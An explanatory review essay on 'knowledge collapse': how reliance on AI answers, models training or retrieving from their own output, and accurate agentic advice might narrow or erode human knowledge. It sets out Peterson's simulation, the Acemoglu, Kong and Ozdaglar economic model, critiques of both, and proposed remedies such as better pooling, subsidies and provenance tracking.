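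The researchers ran 1,528 simulations of this sort with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 79.6% ended in collapse, meaning that all ten answers named the same things for questions about the best of something, or paraphrased each other for general advice. In the most realistic version, where the new articles competed with the original pages in a search, between 74% and 83% of simulations collapsed, depending on the set of questions. The overall figure is slightly inflated, because in some sets of advice questions nearly a third of the simulations met the definition of collapse before the researchers had added anything.

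The models cited 39% of the articles based on their own answers, compared with 9% of other AI-written pages and 7% of human-written ones. A large gap remained among pages that GPT-5.2 rated equally relevant, direct and well organized.

Luck partly determined which items survived. Nine runs of the Twitch question ended with nine different results. The game *Half-Life* appeared in every early answer about the best video games of all time but had disappeared by the end. Common items survived more often than rare ones, as Peterson would expect, but answers can also narrow to an arbitrary selection.

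It is harder to say how much of this happens outside a simulation. None of the runs added new human-written pages, and even a modest supply of fresh text helped a great deal in Le's experiments with small language models. About 40% of the starting pages for one set of questions were already AI-written, yet only 3% of those questions had collapsed at the start. Collapse began when a model found an article built from its own answer to the same question. The researchers say they haven't proved that this is already happening on the web.

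### Models talking to each other

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds with no outside sources, topic or goal. They repeated this with five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models kept introducing new words, but the meaning of the conversation barely changed. On a scale where 0 means identical in meaning, the second half of a conversation averaged only 0.19 from the first ten rounds.

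For comparison, Kong and colleagues matched Reddit discussions with LLM conversations of the same length on the same topics. The human discussions moved 0.14 further from their starting points on the same scale. They also covered a much wider range of meanings at any one time. The Vendi score, which measures that range relative to the amount of text, was 0.31 higher for the human discussions.

The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because people on Reddit have different lives and can bring up something they read that morning, whereas three copies of one model get new input only from each other. But mixing different models didn't reliably help, and neither did any of the other 12 remedies the researchers tried. Turning up the randomness of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, multiplied its vocabulary by 36 but cut its range of meaning from 0.15 to 0.02. Training another model to be more diverse made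 separate conversations differ more, mainly because each filled up with different nonsense.

Chen, Tong and colleagues, in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, also found limits on diversity when groups of models generate ideas together. Stronger, highly aligned models brought diminishing gains.

These conversations are better evidence that AI output is narrow than that it keeps getting narrower. The Vendi score fell by only 0.02 between the early and late stages, which is small next to the 0.31 gap between the models and people, even allowing for differences in how the researchers divided up the text. Most of the narrowness was therefore there early on. The models also didn't all move in the same direction. DeepSeek-V3, for example, moved toward collectivist language, while GPT-4-mini moved toward individualist language.

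### New mathematics

AI can still produce knowledge that people didn't already have. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof came from work with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Existing knowledge didn't contain that proof, so a model in which AI can never reach past a fixed truncation limit is a poor description of what the technology can do. But the proof doesn't show that everyday answers are varied. Alpöge guided the approach until near the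 end, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), while someone who asks a chatbot what causes inflation usually takes the first reply, with no expert to steer it and no program to check it. Kong and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that their experiments don't test whether groups of models can make scientific breakthroughs.

### Evidence about people

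Researchers have repeatedly found AI output to be narrow, using different methods and models, but all the measurements so far are of text that AI produced. Knowledge collapse is a claim about people, who also read books, argue with colleagues and sometimes ignore chatbots. To show that human knowledge is narrowing, researchers would need to track what people know and look for as they come to rely on AI.

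A study of more than 880,000 texts, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, found that LLMs make writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This is mildly reassuring, since Peterson is worried about ideas, not style. But an AI tool could preserve the meaning of what people write and still influence which subjects they think of writing about.

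Kong and colleagues call for long-term studies of people and LLMs together. Such studies would need to record what else people read, because someone who adds a chatbot to their usual sources could easily end up knowing more, even if its answers are less varied than Google's. Peterson is concerned about people who stop using the other sources.

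## Ways to prevent knowledge collapse, and a rival economic model

Peterson thinks society can avoid most of the harm without giving up AI, and says his work doesn't justify an outright ban. The paper's conclusion sets three conditions. People must know that rare knowledge may be valuable and keep looking for it, AI systems must not rely on each other's output, and AI answers must represent the full range of knowledge as well as possible. Each condition corresponds to a setting in the simulation, so one can roughly estimate each remedy's effect there. Two years later, three economists published a model of "knowledge collapse" in which these remedies would not be enough, because the harm comes from AI giving good advice.

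### Keeping people interested in rare knowledge

Peterson wants safeguards against complete or widespread reliance on AI. For every hundred people who read a one-paragraph summary of a book, someone should read the book itself and report what the summaries distort or simplify.

In the simulation, one reader in a hundred would do almost nothing to prevent knowledge collapse. The public distribution gives equal weight to each of its 100 samples. If 99 came from AI and one from the full curve, the region the AI doesn't sample would contain less than half a sample on average, compared with about 45 if all 100 came from the full curve. The reader helps only if other people pay more attention to her report than to another summary, as they might with a good book review. Peterson's model doesn't include that kind of influence.

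Public subsidy would work through the discount rate, by making full samples cheaper. Peterson notes that governments arguably do this already when they support scholarship and art that the market would underprovide, and he suggests extending the model to make the level of subsidy a choice. If AI costs 20% less than a full sample, a subsidy of 20% of the full price closes the gap. If AI is almost free, taxpayers have to cover almost the whole cost of the alternative. They also have to trust officials to pick the right subjects, but officials share their community's epistemic horizon and could easily end up funding topics that are considered obscure but are already widely known.

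Peterson also calls for attention to how journalists who produce information, instead of just passing it on, earn their income. An AI summary can satisfy a reader who would otherwise pay for the reporting behind it. Peterson doesn't say who should replace the lost money. Readers, taxpayers and AI companies are the obvious candidates, but a newspaper that depends on the government or an AI company may find it harder to criticize its funder.

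Telling people when rare knowledge has proved valuable would be cheaper. It would act like a higher learning rate, which reduced the damage in the simulation, but it would work only where somebody can recognize that value.

### Keeping AI systems from feeding on each other

Peterson's second condition rules out chains in which one AI system answers from another's summary. At a minimum, developers would have to distinguish human writing from AI-generated data. Peterson also recommends preserving access to original texts, for example through well-designed retrieval, and having systems produce several results and rank them.

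These measures would weaken the generational effect, which turns a one-time loss into a growing one. Developers would pay to track where their text came from, and archives and publishers would pay to keep the originals available.

Keeping the original text in the training data seems to prevent collapse. In Le's experiments with simple language models, rare words mostly disappeared when each model was trained only on the previous model's output, but all of them survived when Le added each generation's text to everything that came before. Sorting human from machine text is harder. When Le kept only the AI-written sentences that a model of human writing rated most likely, only 2% of the rare words survived, fewer than without a filter, because that filter favors typical sentences. Le also cites a 2025 study by Drayson and colleagues in which a detector of AI text did prevent collapse, so the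 result depends on the filter. Retrieval has a similar weakness, since a system that searches the web can retrieve articles built from its own earlier answers, as in *RAG Collapse*.

### Making answers more representative

Developers commonly use human feedback to train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly. Peterson suspects that people prefer simple, single answers, such as "monetary policy" for the cause of inflation, and suggests designing the training with this in mind. Teachers could encourage students to ask how much of the range of possible answers an AI response covers, as well as whether it is true. Peterson also wants more varied training text and regular monitoring of how diverse the output is. Otherwise, companies may collect whatever text is cheapest, such as social media posts, which leave out people who don't post.

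One remedy is to widen the truncation limit. Its big advantage over the others is that people could go on using cheap AI. In the simulation, an AI that reached two standard deviations from the center did very little harm.

Developers would pay for the training and monitoring, and users would have to read longer answers. If customers prefer a single answer, a company that gives them a survey of economic thought may lose them to a competitor that doesn't. It is also unclear what a representative answer should contain. A doctor wants the common infections listed first, and a list that gives a discredited theory the same space as a well-supported one could mislead people.

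### A model in which good advice does the damage

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, worry about AI that is accurate. All three work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Daron Acemoglu is a Nobel laureate in economics. They don't cite Peterson, and they describe their paper as, to the best of their knowledge, the first theoretical analysis of collective learning in the presence of AI agents. Their mechanism is new, but Peterson had already modeled how people's choices between AI and original sources affect what everyone knows.

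The model divides knowledge into two kinds. A doctor needs general knowledge of how diseases work and context-specific knowledge of the patient. The two are complements, so each makes the other more useful. People acquire both through the same effort. For example, a programmer who tracks down a bug fixes their own program and may also post the solution on a public forum. The post mostly benefits other people, so the programmer doesn't consider that benefit when deciding how hard to work.

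Agentic AI, which gives advice tailored to one user or acts for them, supplies context-specific knowledge directly. People then have less reason to study, and they contribute less to general knowledge.

Formally, a new group of people in each period tries to guess two numbers, one that is the same for everybody and one that is personal. A guess is right if it falls within 1 of the truth. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error, and a guess with precision τ is right with probability

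G(τ) = 2Φ(√τ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A precision of 1 gives a 68% chance of being right, and a precision of 4 gives 95%. If X is the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of personal knowledge, a person who makes effort e can expect a payoff of

U = Δ_G × G(X) + Δ_X × G(X) × G(Y) − e^α/α

Δ_G is the value of getting the general number right, and Δ_X is the extra value of getting both right. α, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply the cost of effort rises. Personal knowledge has no value on its own. If X fell to 0.01, someone would get both numbers right only 8% of the time, even with perfect personal advice.

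Personal knowledge comes from three sources:

Y = 1/σ² + λ_I × e + τ_A

The first term is what people know before they start, the second is what they learn through effort, and τ_A is the precision of the AI's advice. As τ_A rises, extra effort adds less to the chance of a right guess, so people put in less effort.

General knowledge then changes according to

X_next = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + λ_G × I × e))

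Here, I is the size of the community that pools what it learns, λ_G is how much each unit of effort adds to the pool, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. General knowledge decays only when the world changes. In medicine, for example, new diseases and treatments make some old knowledge obsolete.

### The tipping point

Whether general knowledge can collapse depends on how strongly people's effort responds to the reward for it. Economists call this the elasticity of effort, and in this model it equals 1/(α − 1). The critical value is 4, where a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 4%.

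The threshold of 4 comes from comparing how fast the effort needed to maintain general knowledge and the effort people actually make fall when that knowledge is already scarce. If the stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter, while the reward for effort falls by about 29%. With an elasticity of 4, people also cut their effort to a quarter, which is just enough to maintain the stock. With an elasticity of 5, they cut it to 18% and the stock keeps shrinking, while with 3 they cut it only to 35% and the stock recovers.

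General knowledge therefore settles at a positive level when the elasticity is below 4. More accurate AI lowers that level, which approaches zero only as the advice approaches perfection. When the elasticity is above 4, a community can end up with either a lot of general knowledge or none, depending on which side of a tipping point it starts. More accurate AI lowers the high level and raises the tipping point until the two meet. If AI becomes more accurate than that, general knowledge disappears wherever the community started.

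AI can still make people better off up to a point. It improves their decisions immediately, but these gains shrink as the advice gets close to perfect, while the losses grow because general knowledge is worth more when there is less of it. Under a mild technical condition, welfare therefore has a single peak. The MIT Stone Center's plain-language summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), calls this peak a "sweet spot". The proof allows the peak to be at zero, in which case any AI advice would do more harm than good in the long run.

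The best precision can be uncomfortably close to the level that triggers complete collapse. As the community that pools its knowledge becomes very large, the best precision approaches 1/α of that level, or 83% for an elasticity of 5. This leaves little margin for a regulator who has to estimate both.

### Narrow AI and accurate AI

In Peterson's model, AI does harm because it covers only the middle of what there is to know. If it covered everything, an AI sample would be as good as a full one, and its low price would be a benefit. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, better advice discourages people from learning. More representative AI would therefore address Peterson's concern but not theirs. A chatbot could explain every theory of inflation and still tell a saver exactly where to put their money, which would give the saver less reason to learn economics.

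The two papers also mean different things by collapse. Peterson formally defines it as the variance of knowledge shrinking to zero, until only one idea is left. In the other model, the variance of people's error about the general number grows without limit, so they no longer know anything useful about it. Both models do share an economic problem, in that people ignore how their own learning benefits everyone else.

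### Limits on accuracy, or better pooling

Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could prevent collapse by adding random noise to the AI's advice. The regulator would first suspend the advice until general knowledge recovers, then permanently cap the precision of the advice at the level that is best for welfare. The MIT Stone Center summary describes both phases as generally necessary, but the paper says the suspension is unnecessary if enough general knowledge remains. If too little remains, even a complete suspension can't bring it back.

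The proof that this policy is the best of its type uses average welfare over an infinite future, so a suspension of any finite length has no effect on the result, though it would matter to someone who fell ill during it. The cap would also do little to solve Peterson's problem, except by driving people away from AI, because making the common answer less precise doesn't bring back the rare ones.

The other remedy is to pool human knowledge better, through public forums, professional networks and open repositories. In the economists' model, this always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. It isn't enough in Peterson's model, where the community already pools every sample, so AI samples crowd the center. Peterson reports that basing public knowledge on more than 100 samples makes almost no difference and can even distort that knowledge. The results differ because individual errors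 in the economists' model are random and tend to cancel out, while AI samples in Peterson's model all leave out the same things, so adding more of them doesn't help. Pooling would work best for both problems if the contributions came from people who had learned something firsthand, which is another reason to distinguish human from AI text.

AI could do some of the pooling, but Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that an AI system that updates too quickly can't reliably improve learning across a broad range of settings. They also found that replacing specialized local systems with a single global one made learning worse for at least one kind of knowledge, which is an argument for many specialist systems over one chatbot that everybody uses.

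Mandatory training is a third option. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that minimum years of medical training keep doctors' effort from falling too far. This takes up trainees' time and probably raises patients' fees, but it doesn't require making the AI worse.

### The July 2026 critique

After the economists' paper appeared, social media posts claimed it had proved that AI would destroy human knowledge. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) reject that reading but accept the basic problem, that AI can weaken the incentive to produce knowledge others could use. They criticize the economists' 2026 model, but most of their criticisms also apply to Peterson's.

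Their most important objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. Doctors and lawyers have licenses and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning however good AI gets, while people in other fields might stop. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times. This would be useful, but they acknowledge that it wouldn't directly recover the quantity in the model. It would measure how effort responds to AI, whereas the critical value of 4 concerns how effort responds to its reward. Peterson's simulation also lacks a data-based estimate of how readily people switch to AI.

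There is some evidence that people are contributing less in public. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which both papers cite, found that questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. Kallel and El Louadi caution that the discussions may have moved to private chats and company wikis. But other programmers can't search a private chat, so the public would still lose the knowledge unless it came back some other way.

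They also object that the model's categories of knowledge are fixed. AI might create new skills, such as judging a machine's output, and a model that includes only the old ones would exaggerate the loss. The objection applies at least as strongly to Peterson's model, in which the true distribution never changes.

Their claim that the model gives AI no way to create general knowledge is only partly fair. It is true of the basic version, and they cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, as evidence that AI can create such knowledge. But Acemoglu and colleagues also examine a version in which AI adds a steady flow of general knowledge, so the stock never reaches zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. In another version, AI gets better at pooling knowledge as its advice improves, but general knowledge still dwindles unless the pooling improves fast enough. Neither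 version lets AI discover more general knowledge as it becomes more capable, which AlphaFold suggests is a serious possibility. Peterson's model has no such extensions, so the objection applies fully to it.

Kallel and El Louadi consider limits on accuracy politically infeasible because no company wants to make its own product worse, countries compete over AI, and accuracy is hard to define in a regulation. They accept that individual professions could restrict AI advice, as some already do with human advice, but they prefer better pooling. Peterson doesn't ask anyone to make AI less accurate, so this objection applies only to the 2026 model.

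Finally, Kallel and El Louadi note that people have raised similar alarms for millennia, starting with Socrates, who warned in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would weaken memory. Peterson cites the same dialogue, along with Yeh Meng-te, a twelfth-century Chinese writer who argued that the rise of books had led scholars to stop memorizing and collating texts and to repeat errors. This history is a reason to be skeptical of predictions of decline, but Yeh could have been right about what scholars lost even if books did more good than harm. Kallel and El Louadi themselves think AI may differ from earlier tools because it can do the reasoning as well as store the results.

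In a separate response, *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations. In real life, older people can pass on what they know, and Robbins argues that leaving them out affects the model's results about stability.

### Who pays for original learning

All these remedies need people who keep learning firsthand. Rogers' paradox shows why there may be too few of them. Copying takes less effort than learning firsthand, so it spreads until nobody is better off than before. In Le's example, the share of people who find answers themselves would have to rise from 12% to about 25% if AI wrote half of the training text. Once AI writes more than about 88% of the text, asking the AI is no longer worthwhile.

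The paradox weakens when learning is harder for some people than for others. Le assumes that the cost of finding an answer is spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, that a right answer is worth 1, and that AI writes 30% of the text. The average payoff is 0.84, compared with 0.70 without AI. But people whose cost is below 0.19 keep finding answers for themselves and gain nothing from the AI, while everyone else benefits from what they write.

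Paying people to find answers themselves could be worthwhile. Suppose finding an answer costs everyone 0.3 and a public subsidy reduces that to 0.1. By Le's formulas, the share of people who find answers themselves rises from 12% to 47%, and the AI's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%. The average payoff, minus the cost of the subsidy, rises from 0.70 to about 0.81. This assumes that people write all the training text and that the money goes only to those who do the work, which would be hard to check. Still, the result gives some support to Peterson's suggestion of public funding.

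Le's model is more optimistic than the economists' because it assumes people can always find an answer themselves with the same effort as before, so AI never leaves them worse off for long. In the economists' model, AI can do lasting harm because no individual can rebuild general knowledge alone. Peterson's newcomers are in a similar position once the tails have gone. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the subject, since anyone can check a train timetable but a patient can't repeat the clinical trials behind a drug.
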